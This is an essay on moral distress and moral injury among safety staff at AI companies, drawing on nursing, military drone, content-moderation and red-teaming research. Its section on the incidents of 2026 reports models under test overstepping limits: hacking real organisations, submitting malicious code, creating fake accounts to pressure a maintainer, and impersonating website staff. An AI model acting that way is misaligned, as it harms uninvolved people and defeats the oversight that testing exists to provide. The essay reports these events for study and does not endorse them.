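Threatening to resign might achieve more. A man who worked on hospital software told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk with a rushed update. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Another interviewee thought such ultimatums worked better when many employees made them together. The sceptic has a fair point here, since an evaluator who has asked for a delay only once, and politely, cannot be sure that a firmer request would have failed.

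### The fear of a less careful replacement

Safety staff can also argue that if they left, someone less careful would take their place. This is a reason to stay rather than a constraint, because an evaluator who accepts it believes staying is right, and nothing prevents her from staying. If she is unhappy about staying, Fourie's wider definition of moral distress could include her, but Jameton would more likely say she faces a dilemma.

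AI companies reason the same way about themselves. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, had written in a personal capacity that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Coxon, the researcher who resigned that month, said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

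The problem with arguing that a replacement would be less careful is that every company and every employee can say the same, and all of them have a financial incentive to keep believing it. An evaluator can test whether the argument holds in her case by asking what her presence has changed. If her results once led to stronger safeguards, she has some evidence that a careless replacement would have done harm. It is hard to see what a replacement could have made worse if her results have made no difference over several releases.

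She can also be right about her replacement and still be constrained, because even if staying is her best option, it does not give her the power to delay the release.

### Money, visas and reputation

Some people cannot afford to resign. Respondents to Widder and colleagues' survey said that family responsibilities, high prices and dependence on a salary made it harder to act on their concerns, while savings, low debt and helpful parents made it easier. One interviewee no longer needed his pay cheque because he had received life insurance money after his father died. Another said that if you have dependants or a medical condition, you can "talk yourself into" believing you have no real choice. He was describing both real hardship and a way people excuse themselves.

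Safety staff who resign from leading AI companies mostly stand to lose shares, and few risk poverty. Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. An employee who will receive more shares only if she stays has a strong reason to stay. But giving up possible wealth is different from being unable to leave, so future shares are not normally a constraint in Jameton's sense. They could become one if she needed the money for something she could not rightly neglect, such as a relative's medical care. An employee who has already sold some shares may be freer to leave than almost anyone.

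Visas are a better example of a constraint. An interviewee told Widder and colleagues that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie permission to work in the United States to an employer, often have very little time to find another job before they must leave the country. This is an institutional obstacle to resigning, although it comes from the government rather than the employer. It matters more to a researcher with a narrow speciality than to one several companies want to hire.

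Fear for one's reputation can be either an internal or an institutional constraint. One interviewee raised an ethical concern while working on an aid project, and a director told him that the aid sector was small and his career in it was pretty much over. That constraint was institutional because someone with influence had threatened him. A general worry about bad references, without any such threat, is closer to the internal constraints that Wilkinson described.

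### OpenAI's exit agreements

Someone who resigns to warn the public must be free to speak afterwards. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

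After the report, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's earned equity. It removed the terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

These agreements were a constraint in Jameton's sense, because an institution used a penalty to stop people from doing something they might have judged morally required. They restricted what employees could say, not whether they could leave, so the freedom to resign did not remove the constraint. The company was also threatening to take something an employee already owned, unlike the loss of future shares.

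Employees are still bound by ordinary confidentiality agreements, and companies have good reasons for some of them. For example, an evaluator who learns how a model could help make a weapon should not publish the method. But employees may be unsure what else the agreements cover. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may withhold information even from outside reviewers the company has invited, because they fear breaking a contract or because everyone would benefit from a release and a higher company valuation. It recommends that managers explain exactly what employees may say.

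There is some evidence that this caution extends to academic research. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. Such studies may therefore miss the people under the tightest restrictions.

### Studies of technology workers who could leave

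Several researchers have studied technology workers whose skills, like those of safety staff, were in demand. Most participants worked on fairness, privacy or other responsible-AI problems, or were ordinary software engineers. Few if any were safety staff at leading AI companies.

Ali and colleagues mostly interviewed current and former responsible-AI staff, along with four people who worked in machine learning but did not specialise in ethics. The ethics staff usually found their colleagues friendly, but they had no authority to require changes before a launch. Leaders set the launch dates, and product managers controlled the time and money. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch. Staff relied on personal relationships instead of authority, but frequent reorganisations broke these up, and one intern had three bosses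 in three months.

A man whom Ali and colleagues call Dave had started his company's work on AI ethics. He expected to find a serious problem close to a launch one day and have to become a whistleblower, and he realised that nothing would protect him. He said the company did not acknowledge how much stress this caused, and he left. He was free to resign, but while he stayed he had a responsibility that he lacked the seniority to meet.

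For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies between February and July 2023. Participants had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. One of them joined a high-priority project three months before its launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That company had clear ethics guidelines and formal release procedures, but these did not give its ethics staff much power.

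But many participants did not want to make the final decision. They saw their job as giving product teams accurate information, and thought others were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. An evaluator who sincerely takes this view is not constrained when her leaders overrule her, because she has done everything she thinks her job requires. Ahlawat and colleagues add that some participants saw themselves as advisers because they knew they did not own the product, so they may have taken this view partly to cope with their lack of power.

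Their study also suggests that such workers are not always in demand. Companies laid off several participants before or after the interviews, and one participant said that AI ethics teams "can be wiped out overnight". Safety staff at the leading AI companies may be more secure, but the study did not cover them.

The clearest accounts of suffering come from Widder and colleagues, who surveyed 115 people in the summer of 2022, with an average of 17 years' programming experience, and interviewed 21 of them. The engineer who said that developers could always find work was among those who suffered most. A client had asked him to round off the locations of properties, which he thought would wrongly deny some people flood insurance. When he proposed a fix, the client told him she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. He left several jobs over ethical concerns, and was once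 so upset about what his employer wanted him to do that he vomited in the car park before work.

His case is good evidence that some people who can leave still suffer in this way. It does not show how many do, because Widder and colleagues sought out people with ethical concerns. Only one of the 21 interviewees was working at a very large technology company at the time, and he described no concerns about it.

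*Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation, describes "ethical fatigue" but offers limited evidence of constraint. One participant spoke of the burden of becoming "the conscience in the room". The sample was tiny, and the dissertation gives its size as nine, ten and eleven in different places. Three of the ten people in its table of participants had founded their own organisations, and founders are harder to overrule than employees. The founders' fatigue could come instead from customers, competitors or the difficulty of the problem.

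### Moral stress in a city's technical team

Some researchers use the term "moral stress" for what technology workers go through. Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025), in *Why do we do this?*, take their definition from management research, where moral stress is anxiety and unrest caused by a person's "uncertainty about his or her ability to fulfill relevant moral obligations". They treat it as the equivalent of moral distress in nursing, but under Jameton's definition of moral distress the nurse cannot do what she thinks right, while a person with moral stress may only doubt whether she can.

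Rattay spent five weeks with technical teams in the government of a major European city, and followed their meetings online for about three months in all. The research included 13 interviews and 30 team meetings. The published account focuses on one team of five that had adopted the city's ethics toolkit, a set of workshop exercises for finding moral problems in a project. The setting was favourable because the city had spent five years on its ethics programme and the team was keen to take part.

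The toolkit made the team more anxious. In one project, they built a system to measure pavement widths so that wheelchair users could plan their routes, then realised that officials could use it to fine people for badly parked bicycles or misplaced flower pots. "We were so well meaning," one member said, and wondered whether they should have built it at all. The workshops had taught them to look for such problems, but a manager or a politician would make the decision. The team member in charge of following up on ethical questions disliked her title because "it feels heavy".

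Nobody had forbidden these people to act, and resigning would not have told them whether the project was right. They had responsibility without a clear mandate. An evaluator could feel the same strain, without having moral distress in Jameton's sense, if her company invites her to raise every concern but never says which concerns can delay a release.

The evidence comes from one team. Rattay and colleagues chose the concept of moral stress while interpreting their notes, and they did not measure how severe the stress was.

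### Doctors and managers

Doctors are a useful comparison for safety staff because both are well paid, hard to replace and more powerful than nurses. In the British Medical Association's survey, many doctors still recognised moral distress in themselves. The doctor in Türkiye who felt unable to stop treatment had authority over it. High status evidently does not remove every obstacle, although some of that doctor's difficulty came from being unsure what was right.

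Rattay and colleagues describe research by Scott Reynolds and others, who found that managers also suffer when they have to make morally important decisions, especially when they disagree with the organisation about what is right. This can happen even when both options are legitimate. A manager in that position may have plenty of power and still face a dilemma, so the finding supports the broad idea of moral stress better than it supports Jameton's definition.

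### The July 2026 letter

Even the people who overrule safety staff say they are under pressure. In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if necessary. It says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories included senior executives from competing companies (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*), among them Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

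Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. If so, one company holding back might achieve as little as one evaluator resigning.

Competitive pressure does not make it impossible to slow down. Nolan reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. A chief executive who says competition leaves no choice is therefore in much the same position as an evaluator who says her unvested shares leave her none. Both have strong reasons to carry on, but they could stop if they accepted the losses.

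The statement let staff object in public without leaving, and signing it was probably safer because senior executives had signed too. Their support also made it a mild form of dissent. It asked the government for help and did not demand that any company delay a release. An earlier letter put more pressure on employers. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist the US military's efforts to loosen limits on how it could use their AI. An evaluator who wants to change one release would need something more like that letter within two weeks.

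### Whistleblower protection

The law can reduce the fear of speaking up. In 2024 several current and former AI company employees signed an open letter calling for "a right to warn" the public about advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) noted that American whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of the leading models. It also raised the question of whether the law should cover contractors.

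California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a description that closely fits many safety staff. A developer of the most advanced models must not punish these employees, or use a contract to silence them, for reporting concerns if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law itself. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep the person who used it informed of what is happening. Because the law protects employees, contractors who test models may not be covered.

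A company's own promises can be weaker than legal protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% for its support of a culture of speaking up, because the framework refers to a policy on raising concerns but does not itself guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation. The score is based on the framework's text, so it does not show that OpenAI has punished anyone for using the policy. Where SB 53 applies, OpenAI must meet the legal standard regardless of its framework.

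The evaluator in the hypothetical case might well qualify for protection, given what her tests found. If she knows this and tells nobody outside her team, she will find it harder to say that she was prevented from warning anyone. But SB 53 does not give the attorney general broad power to postpone a release, so she could make a protected report and keep her job, and the model could still be released on schedule.

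## Whether the harm must be direct and must already have happened

Nobody is hurt on the day the evaluator's company releases its model. A terrorist might later use the model in an attack, but this will probably never happen, and if it does, it may be years away. The evaluator has never met the people who might be attacked, and dozens of colleagues also worked on the release. By contrast, a soldier who has shot a civilian has usually seen the victim, knows who fired, and knows that the person is dead.

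There are four separate reasons to doubt that moral injury can occur in an AI company: the harm may be distant, shared among many people's decisions, uncertain, or still in the future. Researchers have spent years studying drone crews, who cause harm from a distance, but have hardly studied people who fear they have contributed to a harm that may never happen.

### Harm seen through a screen

Many US drone crews work at bases in the United States, thousands of miles from the people they watch and sometimes kill. Intelligence analysts follow the same video and help decide whom to strike. In WGBH's *the warfare may be remote but the trauma is real* (2017), the commander of one analysts' unit in Virginia said his staff had found mass graves and witnessed executions. In one Air Force survey, nearly one in five such analysts had seen a rape in the past year.

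Some drone personnel develop symptoms of trauma. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) describes a survey of 715 Air Force drone personnel who had all been exposed to at least one traumatic event in real time. Of these, 6.15% met the symptom criteria for PTSD. *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, reports recent estimates of about 4 to 6% for US drone pilots, compared with 4 to 18% for troops returning from Iraq and Afghanistan.

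Other studies are more reassuring. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) compared 2,856 drone operators with the rest of the Army's enlisted soldiers between 2012 and 2014. Doctors diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators and 6.87% of the others. After adjustment for age, combat experience and other differences, the operators' risk of a new diagnosis was still 34% lower. They were also less likely to be screened, so doctors may have missed some cases, but those who were screened scored no worse than other soldiers. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) tested only 41 Israeli drone operators, 78% of whom had viewed battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the levels that suggest a disorder.

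Distance therefore seems to reduce the danger without removing it. Norrholm and colleagues describe a woman they call Jane, who investigated possible errors in drone missions for the Air Force but never flew one. She watched footage of collisions and unintended casualties, often many times, to work out what had gone wrong. After three years she became irritable and withdrew from people, and later she had nightmares in which she was present at the events. When a therapist told her she had PTSD, she answered, "I just watched videos. I can't have PTSD." But the diagnostic manual counts exposure through electronic media if it is part of a person's job.

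Like safety staff, Jane studied the failures of a dangerous technology to prevent more of them, but she saw real casualties, while the evaluator in the hypothetical case sees test results. Intelligence staff who rarely see pictures of combat are a closer comparison. *Sources and Levels of Stress among 70th Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Wing* (Prince, Chappelle and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 1,822 members of a unit that mainly intercepts and analyses communications. They had less burnout and distress than intelligence operators elsewhere in the same part of the Air Force, and they mainly complained about leadership, management, communication, staffing and workload.

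This is what we would expect if seeing violence causes much of the harm, though the units differed in other ways too. Even analysts closer to the fighting often complain about ordinary working conditions. *Sources of Stress and Psychological Health Outcomes* (2019) found that 29% of 1,717 active-duty operators who supported strikes and battlefield surveillance were highly exhausted and 19% were psychologically distressed. The stressors behind the high distress were too few staff, long hours, excessive work and poor communication. Sceptics who expect working conditions to be behind distress in AI companies too can fairly cite these results.

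### Watching harm and feeling responsible for it

The evaluator is unlikely to watch anyone die, but she may feel responsible if somebody does. How closely her situation resembles that of drone crews therefore depends partly on whether they suffer because of what they see or because of their part in it.

Witnessing harm and feeling responsible for it both seem to contribute to PTSD. In a survey of 715 drone personnel, people who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD, as were people who had more often felt shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death. The link with shared responsibility held whether or not they had anticipated the risk to bystanders.

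Colon Rivera (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, examined moral injury itself in about 370 drone personnel. Of six kinds of event, those involving non-combatants and those for which people felt responsible were most strongly linked to moral injury scores. Support from leaders mattered mostly for feelings of betrayal. The moral injury questionnaire asks people about wrongs they have seen, committed or suffered, so some link between events and scores is built into it.

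*Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel* found that, among the stressful experiences of deployed troops, the two strongest predictors of moral injury were feeling responsible for an ally's death and being unable to respond in a threatening situation. The second is interesting for safety staff because it concerns people who could not act, though the troops were in far more immediate danger than anyone faces in an office.

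These studies relied on people's own accounts of their responsibility, and someone who is already depressed may take too much of the blame. SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* describes a study that may provide better evidence. The US defence act for 2026 requires the study, which will cover PTSD and moral injury in drone operators and intelligence support staff. For now, there is fair evidence that people can suffer over deaths they helped to cause from thousands of miles away, but nearly all of this research is about deaths that had already happened.

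### One contributor among many

Many people work on a release, and the evaluator did not approve it. She might still feel two different things about her part.

Complicity means knowingly contributing to a wrong that other people commit. A contribution can count even if it makes no difference to the outcome. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden, a raid so large that no single airman noticeably affected the destruction. He argues that the airmen were accountable because they deliberately took part in a common project. If each were responsible only for the difference he made, none of them would be responsible for much.

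The other is agent-regret, a term the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced in his 1976 essay *Moral Luck*. Williams imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. A passer-by may be very sorry that the child died, but the driver feels something more, because he was the one who did it. Friends will rightly tell him he was not to blame, but Williams thought people would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily and felt only what the passer-by felt.

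Complicity, unlike agent-regret, involves fault. Whether the evaluator was at fault depends on what she knew and what she could do. Devitt (2022), writing about civilians harmed by military teams of people and AI systems, sets out conditions for blame: the person's action must be faulty and a significant cause of the harm, and the person must understand the situation, be able to intervene, and be free to decide. A person can be at fault through recklessness, which means doing nothing to prevent harm they can foresee.

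The evaluator foresaw harm and tried to prevent it by asking for a delay, so she was not reckless. Her testing does not make her complicit either, since it was meant to expose the danger. Her part in the public safety report is harder to judge. If the release was wrong, and she knew the report would make it look more acceptable than it was, she contributed to the wrong and could have refused. She can reasonably feel some complicity, but not the same guilt as the people who chose the release date.

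She has no reason yet for agent-regret about an attack, because none has happened. If somebody uses the model to make a weapon, she could reasonably feel agent-regret even if every decision she made was right. Like a newspaper reader, she would be sorry that the attack happened, but she would also be sorry that it involved a model she had worked on. It is less clear which other staff could reasonably feel this. An engineer who built the model's billing page also worked on the product, but it would be odd if he felt what Williams's driver felt.

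People in long chains of decisions often know only part of the situation. An analyst called Alicia told WGBH that during the early fight against the Islamic State she was not "getting enough of the story behind the strikes." She changed duties for a while and eventually saw an Air Force psychologist. Under Devitt's conditions, a poorly informed person is not to blame unless she kept herself ignorant. Devitt worries that after something goes wrong, the public will punish the operators anyway, while those who designed and deployed the system escape punishment. An evaluator whose name is on a safety report might have a similar fear.

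### Content moderators and trust and safety staff

The idea of moral injury already extends to technology workers who deal with harmful material. The best evidence concerns content moderators, who review posts and images to decide whether a platform should remove them.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 188 moderators in which those who more often saw distressing material had more lasting distress. It also reports that "only 93.1%" had moderate to severe distress, but the word "only" suggests an error, so it is safer to rely on the link between exposure and distress than on the percentage. Other studies it cites found insomnia, intrusive thoughts of child abuse images, and moral injury. Kenyan workers who reviewed graphic content for Meta and OpenAI through a contractor, Sama, have filed lawsuits that cite PTSD, depression and anxiety.

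Like the drone analysts, moderators see cruelty to real people. Their experience is very relevant to a safeguards analyst who reviews violent material all day, but much less so to an evaluator who reads test scores. Many moderators also have low pay and poor access to mental health care, which could account for part of their distress.

In *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026) extend the idea of moral injury to the staff who write and enforce the rules of online platforms. They note that many veterans work in these teams, and that trust and safety staff, like soldiers, suffer from burnout and grief about their jobs. They conclude that research on veterans can help explain these problems among trust and safety staff.

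They argue by analogy and present no data on trust and safety staff. Similar symptoms can have different causes, and burnout can occur without a moral cause. They accept that people closer to violence may have stronger symptoms, and they call for more research. But their claim that moral injury is "a recurring condition" in these teams goes well beyond their evidence.

Another of their arguments doesn't depend on the comparison with war. They think moral injury may come more often from seeing preventable harm that the organisation chooses to give low priority. Staff who lose their jobs may also realise that the protections they built will weaken after they leave. Both situations could arise at an AI company, and the evaluator is already in the first. Interviews with people in these jobs could show whether such experiences do lasting harm.

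### People who test models by simulating misuse

Red-teamers play the part of a malicious user to find out what a model will do. To see whether a model would help spread racist material, for example, a red-teamer may write as a white supremacist would. Pendse and colleagues argue that this is riskier than moderation because red-teamers help create the disturbing material as well as look at it.

Much of their case rests on studies of other occupations, which found higher rates of PTSD symptoms among veterans who had killed, and PTSD symptoms and depression in slaughterhouse workers. But those groups had killed people or animals, while a tester who persuades a model to write something vile has not hurt anyone.

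Pendse and colleagues recognise this gap and try to fill it with a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave what looked like increasingly strong electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The response was weaker but still measurable when she communicated only by text. This is good evidence that pretending to do harm can be stressful at the time, but it doesn't show that the stress lasts. Many testers also work with text, which produced the weaker response.

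The evidence from testers is mixed. Pendse and colleagues cite research by Zhang and others in which red-teamers described moral injury, guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. But in a study by Anthropic, red-teamers felt positively about their work. The two groups may have had different tasks, and neither result shows how common the problem is. The paper by Pendse and colleagues is a position paper and did not include a survey of testers.

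If the evaluator spent weeks posing as a would-be poisoner to get her results, she might feel soiled by it, whatever her company did with them. Rotating staff or giving testers time to step out of the role might help with that, but it wouldn't address her objection to the release.

### Whether taking a risk can itself be wrong

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never finds out. Almost everyone would say the man has done something terrible. If so, exposing someone to risk can violate a moral belief before any harm occurs, and even if none ever does.

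Everybody puts other people at some risk, and doing so isn't always wrong. Anyone who drives to work carefully has a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, and nobody thinks that every commuter commits a wrong. The gunman is different, whether or not the gun goes off, because the risk he imposes is large, has no good purpose, and falls on someone who gets nothing from it and never agreed to it. He could also have avoided it without giving anything up.

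A model release lies somewhere between the two. It may bring large benefits, including to the people at risk, but most of those people never agreed to the danger. The evaluator's argument is strongest if a short delay would have made the safeguards much stronger, because her leaders then exposed people to a risk they could easily have reduced. If the delay would have achieved little, or if the risk was already tiny, the release may be closer to careful driving.

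Some people in the industry believe the risks are enormous. Nolan reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. These estimates are for AI as a whole, not for any one company or release. An employee can also accept such an estimate and believe that his own work lowers the danger. But an employee who accepts it and comes to think that her company is adding to the risk has grounds to feel that she is already taking part in a wrong.

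### A 1% risk of 10,000 deaths

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the release carries a 1% chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, which is 100 deaths on average. Suppose also that 200 employees worked on the release, and that the delay the evaluator asked for would have cut the risk to 0.5%.

Her share depends on how we count it. Dividing the 100 expected deaths equally among 200 people gives half a death each. If the company would have released the model without her, her work on it made almost no difference, and her share is close to zero. Her leaders added 50 expected deaths by refusing the delay. Guilt over all 50 would be out of proportion to her part.

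An average of half a death can also mislead, because the actual outcome will be either no attack (a 99% chance) or a massacre (a 1% chance). If the massacre happens, calculating her share is unlikely to comfort her. If she works on ten such releases and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one attack rises to nearly 10%.

The definitions of moral distress and moral injury do not depend on these figures. The table shows how the definitions would classify her if an attack followed and if none did.

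| Definition | No attack follows | An attack kills 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Jameton's moral distress | Fits if she is distressed and judged the delay morally required | No change |
| Shay's moral injury | Fits only if her leaders betrayed her and this harmed her | No change |
| Litz and colleagues' 2009 account | Fits if she believes the release was a serious wrong and has lasting harm | No change, but self-blame is more likely |
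| Consensus definition | Her part in the release does not fit, because nobody has suffered; betrayal might | Her part fits only if the release was an "inhumane" act |
| VanderWeele and colleagues' moral injury | Fits if the release threatens her moral beliefs and the distress persists | No change |

Only the consensus definition makes the answer depend on whether the attack happens. This reserves a serious term for people who have been involved in actual suffering, and stops anyone who worries about a remote danger from claiming it. But it also means that two evaluators could do the same things, believe the same things and suffer equally, yet only one could have a moral injury, because a stranger built a weapon in one case and not in the other. It would be more sensible to accept that taking a grave risk can be a transgression, and use the requirement of lasting harm to exclude people who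 are merely worried.

The wording of the 2009 account allows for harm that is indirect or has not yet happened, since it includes failing to prevent an act that violates one's moral beliefs, and a reckless release could be such an act. But Litz and his colleagues based their account on soldiers who had seen or done terrible things, so its wording is not evidence that a 1% risk of harm injures people in the same way.

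### Distress about harm that has not happened

The experience of one analyst who spoke to WGBH comes close to showing that moral injury can occur even when no harm has happened. Staff Sergeant Kimi had to make a difficult decision about a situation on her screen, and she decided correctly. Afterwards she "could not stop thinking" about how many people could have died if she had been wrong. She asked for help, and she still thought about it a couple of years later.

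Kimi's story is a single case, and staff in her unit regularly watched people being killed. She was also looking back at a danger that had passed, while the evaluator's danger is still ahead. The evaluator's situation is closer to what Campbell and colleagues call anticipatory distress, which they illustrated with cases but did not measure.

Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (2021). Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried, and more than 45% said that their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. Distress was greater in those who thought their governments were failing or betraying them. People can evidently be troubled by a future harm and angry with those who could reduce it. However, climate change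 was already doing damage, and most respondents had contributed far less to it than an AI company's staff contribute to its models. The survey was also not designed to diagnose moral injury.

Distress may develop differently when the harm has not yet happened. In the crescendo model of moral distress, a nurse's distress falls when the patient dies or moves away. The evaluator's case has no such end point, because the AI model stays in use and each month without an attack makes one seem less likely but doesn't rule it out. She may relax as time passes, or she may never feel that the episode is over. Unlike the nurse, though, she still has a chance to see better safeguards prevent the harm.

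### The incidents of 2026

Some of the harm has already happened. In 2026, AI models under test broke into the systems of real organisations that were uninvolved in the tests.

Several of these cases involved Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for AI developers. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real computer systems during Irregular's tests. The machines running Anthropic's Claude models were connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described the machines as offline. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Irregular said that all three companies' incidents had the same cause, but would not say whether other clients were affected. Nolan also reported that models under internal testing carried out a cyberattack on the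 infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face.

Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. In one July test, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute said that no harm resulted.

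By late August, AI companies and security firms were reconsidering how they tested advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that one of its Gemini models had reached the internet during a test and hacked other companies (MediaPost, *Google Confirms AI Model Hacked Companies In Cybersecurity Tests*, 2026). In October, AI agents in an outside firm's alignment evaluation probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff, but did not access any private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

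The evaluator fears what a criminal may do with a model after release, but in these incidents the damage came from the testing itself, which safety staff and their contractors carry out to prevent damage. A tester who had good reason to think that a machine was offline, and then learned that the model on it had broken into a stranger's company, would be in much the same position as Williams's lorry driver. She would have done nothing wrong, and it would be natural for her to wish very much that it had not been her test. If she had suspected that the machine was connected and carried on to meet a deadline, she would have been reckless, and guilt would be the right response.

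Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the company's models escaped from a test. They were overruled, and the harm then happened, so unlike the evaluator, they don't have to wonder whether the danger was real. They may feel vindicated or angry, or wish they had pressed harder, but nobody has reported how they feel.

The known victims were mostly organisations whose systems were attacked. This is far from a massacre, and such a break-in would not normally count as an "inhumane" act under the consensus definition. But safety staff can no longer assume that any harm connected with their work is still in the future, or that someone else will have caused it.

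## Whether company leaders have betrayed their safety staff

An executive who overrules a correct warning has made a mistake, but has not necessarily betrayed the person who gave it. The leaders of AI companies usually meet two of Shay's three conditions for betrayal, since they have authority over their safety staff and the stakes are often very high. It is much harder to tell whether they meet the third, which is violating "what's right".

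### Authority and stakes

A chief executive who can release a model over its testers' objections has authority over them. The legitimacy of that authority came into question at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that the vast majority of employees had threatened to quit unless he came back. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the removal of three board members who focused on safety "sealed the deal" for him, and that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, seemed to have been "consolidating power". He admitted that he did not know what had happened behind the scenes. Altman formally held his post and most of the staff wanted him in it, which probably makes his authority legitimate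 in Shay's sense.

Nobody has authority over the AI industry as a whole. An Anthropic employee who thinks the race between companies is wrong can blame her own leaders for taking part in it, but she cannot say that OpenAI's executives betrayed her, because they never had authority over her and she never depended on them.

The leaders can hardly deny that the stakes are high, since several of them say so in public. But the decision in dispute must itself be high-stakes. Releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon clearly qualifies, whereas a quarrel over a job title does not, even at a company that builds dangerous technology.

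### Whose idea of what's right

Shay's phrase refers to a moral understanding shared within an organisation. Soldiers broadly agree that an officer should not waste their lives, but staff at an AI company may agree about much less. Platformer argues that most OpenAI employees in 2023 preferred to work at something like a traditional startup, partly because its commercial prospects would make their equity worth millions. A safety researcher who had joined to build AI slowly and carefully had reason to feel let down, but many of her colleagues had never shared her expectation.

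Betrayal is easier to establish when leaders made a specific promise, because staff can compare the promise with what the leaders did. The same is true when leaders lied, or punished someone for using a reporting channel that the company told her to use. A complaint that leaders chose the wrong strategy is weaker evidence of betrayal, since people acting in good faith can disagree about how fast to build AI.

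### What departing staff said

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, looking for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman recounts. In the same series of posts, he described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities and said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Most of this is a dispute about strategy. The remark about computing power is different because OpenAI had publicly promised a large amount of it for the problem his team worked on, though Leike did not accuse the company of breaking its word.

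Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. According to CNN, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and Tech Brew's *One exit after another* quotes his reference to "pressures to set aside what matters most". He saw this difficulty in himself, in the company and in society at large. He named no leader or decision, and he did not say why he was leaving. His complaint is about pressure on a person's own values, which is closer to moral distress, or to the self-reproach that Litz and colleagues described, than to betrayal. Anthropic thanked him for his research and noted that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

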